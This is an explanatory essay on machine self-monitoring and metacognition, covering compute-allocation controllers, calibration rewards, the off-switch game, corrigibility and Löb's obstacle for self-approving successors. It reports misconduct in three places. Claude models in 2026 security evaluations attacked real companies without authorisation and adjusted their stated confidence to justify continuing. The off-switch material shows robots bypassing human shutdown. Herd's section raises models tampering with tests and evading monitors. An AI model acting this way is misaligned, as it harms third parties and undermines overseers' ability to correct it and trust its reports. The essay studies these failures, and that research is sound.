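Monitoring is useful even when nothing has gone wrong, because a machine has to decide whether to act now or think further. Russell and Wefald gave a general way to make this decision in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). They treated a computation as an action that takes time, and is worth performing if the expected improvement in the machine's choice outweighs the loss from delay.

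Suppose a machine is choosing between two plans. It expects plan A to be worth 0.7 and plan B to be worth 0.5. Thinking more about plan B has a 20% chance of showing that it is worth 0.9, and an 80% chance of showing that it is worth only 0.4. If the machine acts now, it will choose A and expect 0.7. If it thinks first, it will switch to B in the first case and stay with A in the second, so it can expect

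0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.74

Thinking is therefore worth 0.04 before subtracting the penalty for thinking. If the penalty is 0.03, the machine gains 0.01 by thinking. If it is 0.05, the machine would lose 0.01 by thinking, so it should act at once.

The general formula, as De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, restate it, is

value of computation = E[value of the best action after computing] − value of the best action now − cost

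E is the average over everything the computation might reveal. The machine should perform the computation with the highest value and stop thinking when no computation has a positive value.

So thinking is useful only if it could change what the machine does. If plan B could be worth at most 0.65, thinking about it would be useless, however unsure the machine was. A rule such as "think longer whenever confidence is below 80%" ignores this. A machine that is only 50% sure of a diagnosis, and cannot learn more by thinking, should order a test or ask someone.

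The formula is hard to apply exactly because a computation may be valuable only for the others it makes possible, a problem that *Search as Computation Allocation* (2026) discusses. Suppose the machine needs two steps to evaluate plan B, with a penalty of 0.01 per step, and learns nothing from the first step alone. The first step alone has a value of −0.01, so a machine that looks only one step ahead will never take it, even though the two steps together have a value of 0.04 − 0.02 = 0.02.

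Finding the best sequence of computations is intractable, but *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) points out that looking only one step ahead has still outperformed no metareasoning at all. Metareasoning should also be limited, because it takes time away from solving the problem. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, studied how to divide resources between metareasoning and problem solving.

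De Sabbata and colleagues trained language models to make this decision without calculating it explicitly. They scored each chain of thought by how much it helped:

score = log P(right answer, given the reasoning) − log P(right answer, without it) − γ × number of tokens

Here γ is the penalty per token. If the reasoning raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the first two terms come to 1.39. If it raises it from 0.8 to 0.9, they come to only 0.12, which would offset the penalty on far fewer tokens. The researchers sampled four chains of thought per question, trained the model on those that scored above average, and repeated the process.

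They compared this with a method that keeps any chain leading to a right answer, whatever its length. For Llama 3.1 8B, their method cut the average reasoning from 215 tokens to 146, while accuracy was about the same (63.5% against 61.9%, with overlapping margins of error). The models also learned to reason less on easy questions than on hard ones. Calculating the score requires the right answer, which a model doesn't have when it is in use, so training has to teach it to recognise when reasoning is likely to help.

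*MetaCtrl* (Wen, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate controller with 4 billion parameters to steer a reasoning model. The controller pauses the model at the ends of paragraphs, reads the work so far, and either lets the model continue or tells it to be more concise, skip unnecessary steps, or conclude. In training, every wrong answer received the same penalty, and right answers received a higher reward if they were shorter. The controller therefore couldn't increase its reward by stopping early with a wrong answer.

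The table shows the average accuracy of two reasoning models on three mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, with the change in text length in brackets. The controller trained only with the smaller model. D-Prompt is a prompting method.

| | 7 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 53.3% | 62.3% |
| No thinking | 47.2% (−65%) | 57.3% (−66%) |
| D-Prompt | 52.0% (−5%) | 60.3% (−7%) |
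| Trained controller | 59.0% (−47%) | 62.1% (−46%) |

Turning off thinking cut the most text but lowered accuracy by five or six points. The controller cut the text by nearly half and made the smaller model more accurate. The larger model's accuracy fell only slightly, because of one problem in a contest of 30.

The controller's success with a model it had never seen suggests that it relies on general signs of progress, such as the reasoner having already reached an answer. That makes it easy to reuse, but controlling a model well doesn't show that it knows that particular model's strengths and weaknesses. The training reward also counted only the reasoner's tokens, not the controller's own work.

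Chuprov, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Artificial Intelligence Needs Meta Intelligence*, include that work in the quantity they want designers to minimise:

average of (task loss + α × running cost) + β × complexity of the controller

Task loss measures how badly the system performs the task. The designer chooses the numbers α and β to set how much each of the two kinds of penalty counts.

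Suppose a small model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and uses 1 unit of compute per question, while a large model gets 5 wrong and uses 10 units per question. Let α be 0.01 and let task loss be the error rate. Always using the small model scores 0.20 + 0.01 = 0.21, and always using the large one scores 0.05 + 0.10 = 0.15. Suppose a controller sends 30 questions to the large model, including 16 of the 20 that the small model would get wrong. If the large model gets 4 of those 30 wrong, the system makes 8 mistakes, uses an average of 3.7 units per question, and scores 0.08 + 0.037 = 0.117. The controller is worth having if its complexity adds less than 0.033 to the score.

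If the controller chose its 30 questions at random, the system would make about 15.5 mistakes and score 0.192, which is worse than always using the large model. The controller saves money only if its monitoring can identify which questions the small model will get wrong.

Chuprov and colleagues illustrate their proposal with federated learning, in which many computers, called clients, train a shared model without exchanging their data. Twenty clients trained a model to classify retinal scans over 20 rounds. Four had flipped all the labels in their data, so they sent harmful updates. The central server inspected each client's update and could exclude it.

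The researchers compared six ways of combining the updates. Two of them, Trimmed Mean and Bulyan, failed to exclude all the bad clients in some rounds, and the shared model ended up with a higher loss. A method that adjusts its filtering over time learned fastest. It worked best when it excluded clients more than 2.5 standard deviations from the norm.

This is a useful example of monitoring that leads to control, but it counts as self-monitoring only if the server and its clients are one system. The bad clients were also wrong about everything, which probably made them easier to catch than a mostly reliable client with a few errors.

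### Rewarding accurate confidence

A developer can also train a model to report its confidence truthfully. The Brier score, which penalises the squared distance between confidence and outcome, gives it a reason to do so. Suppose the model's chance of being right is p and it reports confidence f. Its expected penalty is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The reported probability f affects only the first term on the right, which is smallest when f = p. If the model has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 60% gives an expected penalty of 0.24. Reporting 90% gives 0.33, and reporting 100% gives 0.40.

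Some reasonable-looking penalties would teach a model to exaggerate its confidence. Suppose the penalty is the absolute difference between the model's confidence and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A model that is right 60% of the time would then receive an average penalty of 0.48 for reporting 60% confidence, but only 0.40 for reporting 100%.

The Brier penalty has a loophole if it is the whole reward. A model can avoid any penalty by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence. A developer can close the loophole by adding one point for each right answer. With truthful confidence, the expected reward is then

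p − p(1 − p) = p²

This rises with p, so the model scores best by giving the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence truthfully. Park and colleagues found a similar loophole when they rewarded only correct reports, and closed it the same way, by giving a point for each right answer.

The models reported only "yes" or "no", so their reward was simpler than the Brier score. The best policy under this reward is to say "yes" whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so it doesn't teach a model to distinguish 51% from 99%. It still made the models better at separating their right answers from their wrong ones.

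Training for calibration greatly reduced a model's calibration error but hardly improved its sensitivity. In principle, a Brier reward increases with both kinds of improvement, because the term p(1 − p) shrinks as a model gets better at separating answers that are almost certainly right from those that are almost certainly wrong. But a very overconfident model can gain a lot of reward just by lowering all its confidence estimates, so a developer should measure sensitivity separately.

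Rewarding a model for truthful reports can't give it knowledge it lacks. Yax and colleagues found that on unfamiliar topics, trained confidence may track how consistent a model's answers are rather than how accurate they are.

### Prompting and scaffolding

The easiest method is to leave the model as it is and change its instructions or the program that runs it, called a scaffold. Most work on metacognition in language models takes this approach, according to Johnson and colleagues. A developer might prompt the model to reason step by step, or ask it "could you be wrong?" after it answers. A scaffold might have the model explore several lines of reasoning and compare them. In a system called MIRROR, one part writes a private monologue and another uses it to reply to the user.

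These methods can help because the text a language model writes becomes part of its input, so a doubt it writes down can affect what it writes next. But a model can write that information is missing and then invent it anyway, as the tests of unanswerable questions showed.

Prompting can also make performance worse. In Wen and colleagues' comparison, D-Prompt lowered the larger model's accuracy slightly on all four benchmarks, by 0.4 to 3.3 points, and saved little text. Wen and colleagues argue that prompting methods often have to set a budget or strategy from the question alone, before it is clear how the reasoning is going. A prompt can also help one model and hurt another. For example, the document about introspection helped Qwen detect injected concepts but made Llama-70B worse at it.

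Johnson and colleagues suspect that prompts and ordinary training may not be enough. While a language model produces a token, later layers of the network don't send information back to earlier ones. They offer several ideas for changing the design, which they describe as speculative and don't test:

- **Checkpoints.** The system would pause whenever its confidence fell below a threshold, then try again or look for outside verification. *Meta-R1* and *MetaCtrl* already test related designs, though neither uses a calibrated confidence threshold to decide when to pause.
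- **Reliability tags.** Developers would label training sources with estimates of their reliability, and the system would trust a source less if its information often led to errors. The proposal is untested here, and it may be hard to trace an error to one source among billions of documents.
- **Offline reflection.** The system would periodically stop acting, replay earlier reasoning, compare alternatives and update its calibration. This is also untested in their article.
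- **Two-stage training.** Developers would first train a model to recognise when a strategy such as intellectual humility is appropriate, then train it to carry out the strategy. Johnson and colleagues propose this without an experiment.

Some of these ideas would take a lot of computation to run for every question. People may solve a similar problem through practice. Conway-Smith (2026), in *Metacognitive Skill Learning*, argues that deliberate self-monitoring gradually becomes fast and automatic, as driving does. A developer might similarly train a model on examples where a slow scaffold worked well, so that the model no longer needs the scaffold.

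### When a monitor fails or doesn't help

A monitor can make mistakes too, as Chuprov and colleagues acknowledge. This is less serious if its mistakes differ from those of the system it monitors. Suppose a medical machine makes 20 mistakes and a monitor catches 60% of them, leaving 8. If 12 of the 20 come from errors in textbooks that both were trained on, the monitor may catch none of those, which would leave at least 12. A monitor with different training data, or one that compares predictions with what happens, has a better chance of catching these shared mistakes.

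Adding a second monitor to watch the first would raise the same problem and require more computation. Anderson and Perlis avoid an endless series of monitors by keeping the loop simple and giving it a clock. If the loop makes no progress for long enough, the system treats the delay as an anomaly and has to abandon the goal, postpone it or seek help. The clock prevents the loop from running forever, but it doesn't correct a monitor that quickly reaches the wrong conclusion.

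In systems that sort things into several categories, detecting errors accurately can make overall performance worse if the system can't reassign the rejected cases well enough. Chuprov and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis by Shakarian and others for this finding.

A designer has to test a monitor together with the action it triggers. For example, suppose a machine diagnoses disease A in 100 patients and is right about 70. A monitor flags 40 of the diagnoses, including 25 of the 30 mistakes. If the machine changes all 40 to disease B, it loses the 15 flagged diagnoses that were right and corrects only the mistakes in which the patient has disease B. If there are 10 of those, it ends up with 65 right diagnoses, five fewer than before. The same monitor would be useful if the machine sent the 40 patients to a specialist who diagnosed most of them correctly.

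The last objection is that larger models and cheaper computation may make special designs unnecessary. Chuprov and colleagues reply that reasoning about uncertainty should make a system of any size more robust, and that saving computation will still matter for cost, access and the environment. They also reject generating many answers and checking them afterwards, because this uses more computation and can be too slow for real-time decisions.

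The experiments partly support them. Accuracy was 7.6 points higher with Wen and colleagues' small trained controller than with a 552-billion-parameter model in the same role, so size alone did not produce good control. In Dong and colleagues' tests, replacing a 3-billion-parameter monitor with a 14-billion-parameter one improved accuracy by only 0.1 points and used 18.6% more tokens. But Wen and colleagues' controller did not improve the accuracy of the 32-billion-parameter reasoner, which is itself far smaller than today's best models. For stronger models, a separate controller may be useful mainly for saving computation.

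## Would it make a machine safer?

A machine that can tell which of its judgements are doubtful can avoid some harm by not acting on them. How much this helps depends on how heavily the machine weighs the harm and whether its doubts cover what is wrong. Some researchers also hope that self-knowledge would make machines accept correction or keep good values, but the case for this is weaker.

### Declining to answer

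Suppose a right answer earns a machine 1 point, a wrong answer costs it 4, and abstaining scores 0. If its chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − 4(1 − p) = 5p − 4

This is above zero only if p is above 80%.

If Models A and B from the scoring example answered all 100 questions, each would get 70 right and score 70 − 120 = −50. Model A, always 70% confident, abstains on every question and scores 0. Model B answers only the 60 questions on which it is 90% confident, gets 54 right, and scores 54 − 24 = 30. Both models avoid the loss because they are calibrated, and Model B's extra 30 points come from its sensitivity.

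Suppose Model B moves to an unfamiliar domain, where confidence often becomes less accurate. It is still 90% confident on 60 questions but gets only 30 of them right, so it scores 30 − 120 = −90. Model A, if its confidence stays at 70%, still abstains and scores 0. Model B does more damage because it acts on confidence that is no longer accurate. If more than a quarter of its work came from such domains, its users would be better off with a machine that never answered.

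Abstaining can also do harm. If each abstention loses 1 point, perhaps because a patient goes untreated, answering is the better choice whenever the chance of being right is above 60%. Model A should then answer every question, even though its confidence hasn't changed, because it would lose 50 points by answering and 100 by abstaining. Someone has to decide how bad each outcome is, because a model's self-knowledge can't determine that.

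Abstention does less harm when a person can take over. Liu and colleagues give the example of a clinical system that responds "I don't know" when the evidence conflicts or key information is missing, and sends the case to a clinician. They also describe theoretical work in which people make better decisions with a less accurate system if its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones more clearly. Suppose a doctor has time to check 40 of a machine's 100 answers and corrects every mistake in those 40. With Model B, the doctor checks the 40 doubtful answers and ends up with 54 + 40 = 94 right. If a machine gets 75 right but has the same confidence in all 100 answers, the doctor has to choose 40 at random and ends up with about 45 + 40 = 85 right.

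### Doubting one's goals

A machine can be right about the facts and still pursue the wrong goal. People may then need to stop it, but a machine with a goal usually has a reason to avoid being stopped. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when a machine would leave its off switch alone.

In their game, a robot's goal is to do what is best for a person, but it is uncertain what that is. It can act at once without consulting the person, announce its plan and wait, which gives the person a chance to switch it off, or switch itself off.

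Suppose the planned action is worth 10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise, and the person knows which. The robot's options then have these expected values:

- **Acting at once:** 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2
- **Switching itself off:** 0
- **Waiting:** 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is best because the person will stop the robot only if the action would be bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and it is strictly better whenever the robot is unsure whether the action would be good or bad.

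The advantage of waiting shrinks as the robot becomes more confident. If it is 99% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 9.8 and waiting is worth 9.9. If it is certain, it gains nothing by waiting, and even a small chance that the person will make a mistake is a reason to bypass them.

To include such mistakes, let p be the robot's probability that the action is good and e the chance that the person makes the wrong choice. Waiting is then worth 10(p − e) and acting 10(2p − 1). So the robot should wait only if

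e < 1 − p

A robot will wait for a person only if the person is less likely to make a mistake than the robot. A robot that is 60% sure it is right will wait for a person who is wrong 2% of the time, but a robot that is 99% sure won't.

Bypassing the person can be the right decision. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that takes a toddler to preschool and should not offer the toddler an off switch. Later work by Milli and others, summarised in *The Veto Variable* (2026), found that a machine with a good model of what people want can serve an error-prone person better by sometimes disobeying. But if the robot is 99% sure that acting is right when the true probability is only 60%, it will act for an expected value of 2, when waiting for the person who is wrong 2% of the time would have been worth 5.8.

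Accurate confidence therefore matters in this game. An overconfident robot is hard to correct, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an underconfident one is ineffective. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that if the person is partly rational, the robot will leave its switch alone only if it is uncertain.

However, the robot has to be uncertain about what people want, and a machine can know the limits of its knowledge without doubting its goals. A medical machine whose fixed goal is to treat as many patients as possible might know exactly how reliable each of its diagnoses is and decline to make the doubtful ones. But if a doctor tried to switch it off because it was treating people who would recover anyway, the machine would learn nothing relevant to its goal. Being switched off would just mean treating fewer patients, and better calibration about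 medicine wouldn't change this.

The robot in the game avoids the problem because its designers have already given it the goal of serving the person. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that giving a machine that goal is a difficult open problem.

### When doubt isn't enough

Even a robot with the right kind of goal may not defer. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) discusses an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors, in which an AI assistant is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. The assistant treats every value the booking could have for her between −40 and 60 as equally likely. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average, while asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5.

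Neth objects that the assistant might misunderstand Alice's answer, for example over a noisy line. With the second range, if the assistant expects to mistake "yes" for "no" or the reverse with probability e, asking is worth 40.5 − 41e, so it should book without asking if e is above about 1.2%. With the first range, it should ask unless e is above about 31%.

Neth's other objection is more awkward for supporters of machine self-knowledge. The argument for deferring resembles a theorem that free information never makes a decision-maker worse off in expectation. The theorem assumes that the decision-maker is certain to update its beliefs correctly, but no realistic machine can always do so, because exact updating can take an impractical amount of computation. A sufficiently self-aware machine would know this and give some probability to misusing what it learned. Neth points out that it can sometimes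 be rational for such a machine to refuse free information. Self-knowledge could therefore remove a guarantee that a more naive machine would have.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also acknowledge that their robot has only one source of information about what the person wants. If it had other sources, it might disable its off switch, consult those sources, and then decide what to do.

A further problem is that the robot's doubts may not include the possibility that is true. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a machine chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth

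2 − 52θ

Here θ is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and only the person knows which. The risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, which is either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, however, a programmer has made a sign error, and the machine uses 2 + 52θ instead. It then calculates that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so it takes the action whatever the person recommends, and ignores a later instruction to shut down.

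The faulty machine is uncertain about θ and gives each value the correct probability, but it has no doubt about the sign. There is a 5% chance that the sign is wrong and θ is 1, and the resulting loss of 50 lowers the expected value by 2.5, which is more than the machine can ever earn. Like language models that give the same wrong answer every time, Carey's machine has a mistake built into everything it compares, so its confidence can't reveal the mistake.

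If the designers hard-code the machine to obey the shutdown instruction, the person can recommend the safe action and shut the machine down if it disobeys. The expected value is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. This safeguard fails if the machine can avoid the situations in which the instruction works. Carey therefore wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately and that the machine has no incentive to remove, even if much of the rest of its code is wrong.

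*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) also moves safety out of the main goal. It proves that, across a broad class of situations, no machine that maximises a single reward can meet all of a standard set of conditions for accepting correction. It proposes separate rewards in a fixed order of priority, with the safety rewards ahead of the task reward. Like Carey's module, this ordering makes stopping depend less on whether the machine recognises its own mistake.

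### Good reasoning in place of fixed values

Johnson and colleagues suggest aligning machines with good reasoning strategies, in addition to or perhaps instead of particular values. They doubt that finding the right goals to give a machine is the best approach, because people disagree about values. For example, they disagree about whether liberty matters more than happiness, and about whether a chatbot should just give accurate information or also avoid reinforcing stereotypes. Values also change, so a machine that permanently adopted today's values might hold back moral progress.

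One such strategy is a bias towards inaction. The machine would refrain from any action that risked harm according to at least one of several, possibly conflicting, human norms. To do this, it would have to learn the different perspectives and avoid being overconfident about them. Suppose a family asks a medical machine not to tell a patient about a serious diagnosis. Some norms support the family's request, while others prioritise the patient's right to know. The machine would recognise the conflict and ask a doctor before telling or deceiving anyone.

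This strategy might catch a mistake like Carey's sign error, if the machine judged harm separately from its faulty estimate of value. It also doesn't require anyone to put all human values on one scale. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that a machine in the off-switch game has to allow for people who have no settled preference between some options.

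But the strategy still requires value judgments about which norms count and how much risk is too much. Nearly every medical treatment risks some harm, and so does withholding it, as the abstention example showed. Good reasoning strategies can also serve bad ends, since a fraudster can be humble about what they know and consider many perspectives.

Johnson and colleagues' proposal relies on institutions as well as the machine itself. They compare AI alignment to the problem of getting people with different interests to live together, which societies handle partly through governments and markets. They see AI systems as a new kind of agent within these institutions, which should let human and machine values continue to develop. They haven't tested either part of the proposal.

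### Catching errors and drift

Herd's 2023 essay treated machine self-understanding mainly as a danger. In *Human-like metacognitive skills will reduce LLM slop and aid alignment and capabilities* (2026), Herd argues that some of the same abilities could make AI safer. People often feel an urge to shout at or punch someone, but they usually stop and reconsider. A language model with similar habits that was about to cheat on a programming task by tampering with its tests might notice that this goes against most of its training and instructions.

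Herd thinks this will matter more once models have long-term memory, because their goals could then change as they work. A model might suddenly conclude that it should pursue a new goal. Before saving that goal to memory as a high priority, a model with good metacognition could check whether it would still endorse the goal after more thought.

These checks can only compare a decision with the model's other values, so they help only if those values are mostly good. Suppose a model considers each decision three times, independently, and follows the majority. If it makes a bad judgement 5% of the time, its decisions will be bad only about 0.7% of the time. But if it makes a bad judgement 60% of the time, its decisions will be bad about 65% of the time. Herd makes the general point that better metacognition makes a misaligned system "more competently misaligned". Self-monitoring might also help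 such a system evade human oversight.

Herd also hopes that metacognition will make AI more useful for safety research. Current models tend to agree with their users and produce convincing work that contains mistakes. Researchers who relied on them could adopt a flawed safety plan even if no model intended to deceive them. A model that caught more of its own mistakes would reduce this risk.

One reader replied that developers train models partly on what people like, so better metacognition might improve the models' code a lot but their conversation only slightly. Herd agreed that the incentive to please users would remain. A model might still praise a user's plan after identifying it as bad.

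Herd was unsure whether to publish the argument, because better metacognition would also make AI more capable and bring dangerous systems closer. Herd guesses that better metacognition would still do more good than harm if developers improved it faster than other abilities.

### The 2026 cybersecurity incidents

These arguments can be tested against four incidents that Anthropic analysed in September 2026. All four happened during exercises in which a Claude model had to break into a fictional company's computer system and find a hidden piece of information. The instructions said that the model had no internet access, but it did because the exercises had been configured wrongly.

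| Model | What it did | How it described its target |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software, then used a security company's leaked credentials to enter its database | Part of a simulated internet |
| Internal research model | Broke into another organisation's system after its own target shut down | Simulated, until it recognised a real company and stopped |
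| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name was almost the same as the fictional one's | Real, but part of the exercise |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into another organisation's system after accidentally making its own target unreachable | Part of the exercise |

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents. At the time, the company thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed the systems were part of a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased in favour of continuing, and that the models were reckless.

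The bias was clearest in Mythos 5. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence on its own, and the copies judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised evidence as real in only 1% of its actions. It explained most of the rest as features of an elaborate simulation. So the model could recognise real evidence, but mostly failed to do so during the incident. A machine that checked whether it was explaining away everything inconvenient might have noticed this bias.

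More accurate beliefs probably wouldn't have been enough to stop Mythos 5. The researchers went back to the point where it was about to commit to uploading the package, and added stronger signs that the internet was real. The model then said that its target might be real in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it went outside the exercise about as often as before, in roughly 45% of replays. In one response, it noted that this looked like the real PyPI or a very complete simulation, then added "proceeding regardless".

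In one exchange, the researchers asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. If completing the step is worth 1 and harming a real company costs L, going ahead is worthwhile only if

0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × L > 0

This requires L to be below 19. Harming a real company is surely more than 19 times as bad as failing one step of a test, so a 5% chance should have been enough to stop the model. When the researchers asked why it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1% or 2%. Across many similar conversations, it withdrew its earlier admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. The model seems to have adjusted its stated confidence to suit what it was already doing.

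A statement that the target was definitely on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, though in 22% of replays the model then looked for a simulated way to upload the package. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped the plan 90% of the time when it was the last thing the model had read, but only 40% of the time when it had come three turns earlier. A single checkpoint at the start of a long task may therefore do little good.

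Better self-knowledge might have helped Opus 4.7 more. The model knew that the company was real, so extra evidence of this made no difference. It wrongly assumed that it had permission, and in replays it questioned that assumption in only 1.5% of cases. Yet when the researchers asked it what the system was, it gave an average probability of 25% that it belonged to a real company unconnected to the exercise. When they asked who had authorised the attack, and whether the permission covered a real company's systems, it always conceded that it did not have permission.

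So Opus 4.7 didn't know whether it was authorised, and because it didn't notice this, it had no reason to check. A habit of asking where its permission came from might have prevented the attack. The model did respond to information about authorisation. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted cut the share of replays in which the model accessed the system from 69% to 23%, and most of the remaining access was read-only. An explicit ban in the model's instructions cut the share to zero.

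The evidence from the research model is mixed. It spent a long time testing whether the internet was real and reached the wrong conclusion, although a fresh copy judged 66% of the same evidence to be real. When the researchers asked whether its reasoning had been biased, it always admitted at least some bias, and it changed its conclusion 28% of the time. This suggests that asking itself the same question could have helped. But when they showed it only unambiguous evidence that its surroundings were real, it always looked for other targets that might be simulated. In the original incident it stopped once it recognised a real company, but it did so in only 5.5% of replays from that point.

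Giving the research model a way out was more effective. When the researchers added an instruction saying it could end the task without penalty if its environment had failed, it gave up within four turns in every replay from the point where it found its target gone. The early version of Opus 4.6 had also recognised that its task had become impossible and tried to end it, but the command didn't work because of another configuration error. It tried seven more times during the session. Its self-knowledge was good enough for it to recognise when to abstain, but the people who set up the exercise had failed to make abstaining possible. It should still have questioned whether the other systems it found were fair targets, which it almost never did.

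A machine's report on its own situation can also make a monitor less accurate if the report is wrong. When Anthropic tested one of its monitoring systems on the Mythos 5 incident, the system flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the system to treat nothing as real. When the researchers removed the reasoning and left the actions, it flagged about 50%.

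These experiments are limited because the researchers edited and replayed transcripts, which can't perfectly reproduce the original conditions, and relied on other language models to classify most of the responses. Proper isolation from the internet would also have prevented the failures they studied, regardless of the models' self-knowledge.

Training seems to have reduced the problem. Anthropic has built training tasks that cannot be completed legitimately and that reward a model only for accepting failure. This gives credit for abstention, much as Kalai and colleagues recommend for benchmarks. A version of Mythos 5 trained with more of these and similar tasks averaged about 2.8 for biased reasoning, against 4.1 for the released model, on a scale from 1 to 10 where lower is better. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs, while the newer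 Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%. The newer models took these actions only after saying, correctly, that the environment was fake.

When Anthropic trained Mythos 5, it made one version of the model with an early set of such tasks and one without. It released the version without them because staff found it much more usable and some weak evidence suggested that the tasks made models lazy. Anthropic now considers that decision a mistake.

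## Can a machine vouch for its own reasoning?

A mathematical proof, unlike the confidence Mythos 5 stated, can't change to suit whoever wants it. The strictest form of self-knowledge would therefore be a machine's ability to prove its own conclusions true. Two theorems, by Kurt Gödel and Martin Löb, limit how far any machine can do this.

A formal system consists of axioms and rules for deriving further sentences from them. A standard example is Peano arithmetic, whose axioms describe the whole numbers. A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, so a simple program can check it. Gödel gave every sentence and proof a number, so the claim "Peano arithmetic proves P" becomes a claim about numbers, which Peano arithmetic can itself express.

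### What a system can prove about itself

Let S be Peano arithmetic, or any stronger system whose axioms a computer can list. Write □P for the sentence "S proves P". S then has three properties:

1. If S proves P, then S also proves □P, because S can carry out the check of a finished proof.
2. S proves that if □(P → Q) and □P, then □Q, because joining the two proofs gives a proof of Q.
3. S proves □P → □□P, which is the first property stated inside S.

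The third property is the KK principle with "proves" in place of "knows", so S meets a standard that philosophers doubt people can meet.

None of this implies that what S proves is true. For that, S would need to prove □P → P, "if S proves P, then P", for every sentence P. Anyone who accepts the axioms of S will think this is obvious. But Löb showed in 1955 that S can prove it only where it adds nothing:

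if S proves □P → P, then S proves P

The proof uses a sentence L that amounts to "if S proves this sentence, then P". Gödel's numbering makes such sentences possible, and S proves that L is equivalent to □L → P. The proof also assumes that S proves □P → P.

1. S proves L → (□L → P), which is half of the equivalence.
2. By the first property, S proves that it proves this: □(L → (□L → P)).
3. Using the second property twice, S proves □L → (□□L → □P).
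4. By the third property, S proves □L → □□L. Combining this with step 3, S proves □L → □P.
5. S proves □P → P by assumption, so S proves □L → P.
6. But □L → P is equivalent to L, so S proves L.
7. By the first property, S proves □L.
8. From steps 5 and 7, S proves P.

The argument works for any P, so if S could prove □P → P for every P, it would prove every sentence, including the false ones.

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, from 1931, predates Löb's theorem but is a special case of it. Let P be "0 = 1". S is consistent if it never proves a contradiction, which for S means never proving 0 = 1. If S could prove that it never does, it could also prove □(0 = 1) → 0 = 1, since a conditional with a false first part is true. By Löb's theorem, S would then prove 0 = 1. So if S is consistent, it can't prove its own consistency.

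This doesn't make S unreliable. A person who trusts S can add the missing sentences as axioms, and the resulting system proves that S is sound, meaning that whatever S proves is true. But the new system can't prove its own soundness either.

### Approving a successor

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, applies Löb's theorem to machines that redesign themselves. An agent "tiles" if it can approve a successor that reasons as it does, that successor can approve another, and so on.

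Suppose a machine runs a chemical plant and may act only after proving in S that the action is safe. It is considering whether to hand over to a faster machine that follows the same rule. It might reason as follows:

1. The successor will open a valve only if it has proved in S that opening the valve is safe. The machine can establish this by examining the successor's program.
2. So if the successor opens the valve, S proves that opening it is safe.
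3. So if the successor opens the valve, opening it is safe.

The last step fails because it needs the sentence "if S proves that opening the valve is safe, then it is safe", and by Löb's theorem S proves that sentence only if it already proves that opening the valve is safe. The machine could look for that proof itself, but it would have to do the same for everything the successor might ever do, which would leave little reason to build a successor. The machine lacks what *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls Vingean reflection, the ability to trust a future self to pursue one's goals without predicting exactly what it will do.

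The problem can arise even if the machine is never replaced. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, describes a machine that builds an assistant to prove theorems for it. The assistant reports that it has proved the sentence the machine needs before it can act. The machine knows that the assistant reasons in S, and so knows that a proof exists, but it still has to check the proof line by line. The same problem can arise with the machine's own reasoning. It might find a short proof that an astronomically long proof exists, but be unable to act because it can't write out the long one.

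One way to restore approval is to give each successor a weaker system. Let S₁ be S with added axioms stating that whatever S proves is true, let S₂ do the same for S₁, and so on up to S₁₀₀. A machine that uses S₁₀₀ can approve a successor that uses S₉₉, which can approve one that uses S₉₈. After 100 replacements the extra axioms run out, so the designers have to fix the number of replacements in advance. Each new machine also has a weaker logic than the last, even though it should be more capable. The new machine can't restore the lost axioms, because approving a machine with a stronger system is harder than approving one with the same system.

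The loss at each step can be small. *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) notes that ZFC, the standard axioms for set theory, proves the consistency of any finite set of its own axioms. A machine using ZFC could therefore show that a successor limited to some large finite set of those axioms would never contradict itself. But the successor couldn't prove that set consistent, so it would have to give up something more to approve the next machine.

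### Acting on the knowledge that a proof exists

A designer might try to avoid the problem by changing the rule for acting. Weaver considers a machine that treats □P as permission to do whatever P would permit. This rule handles the cases of the assistant and the astronomically long proof, but fails in two others.

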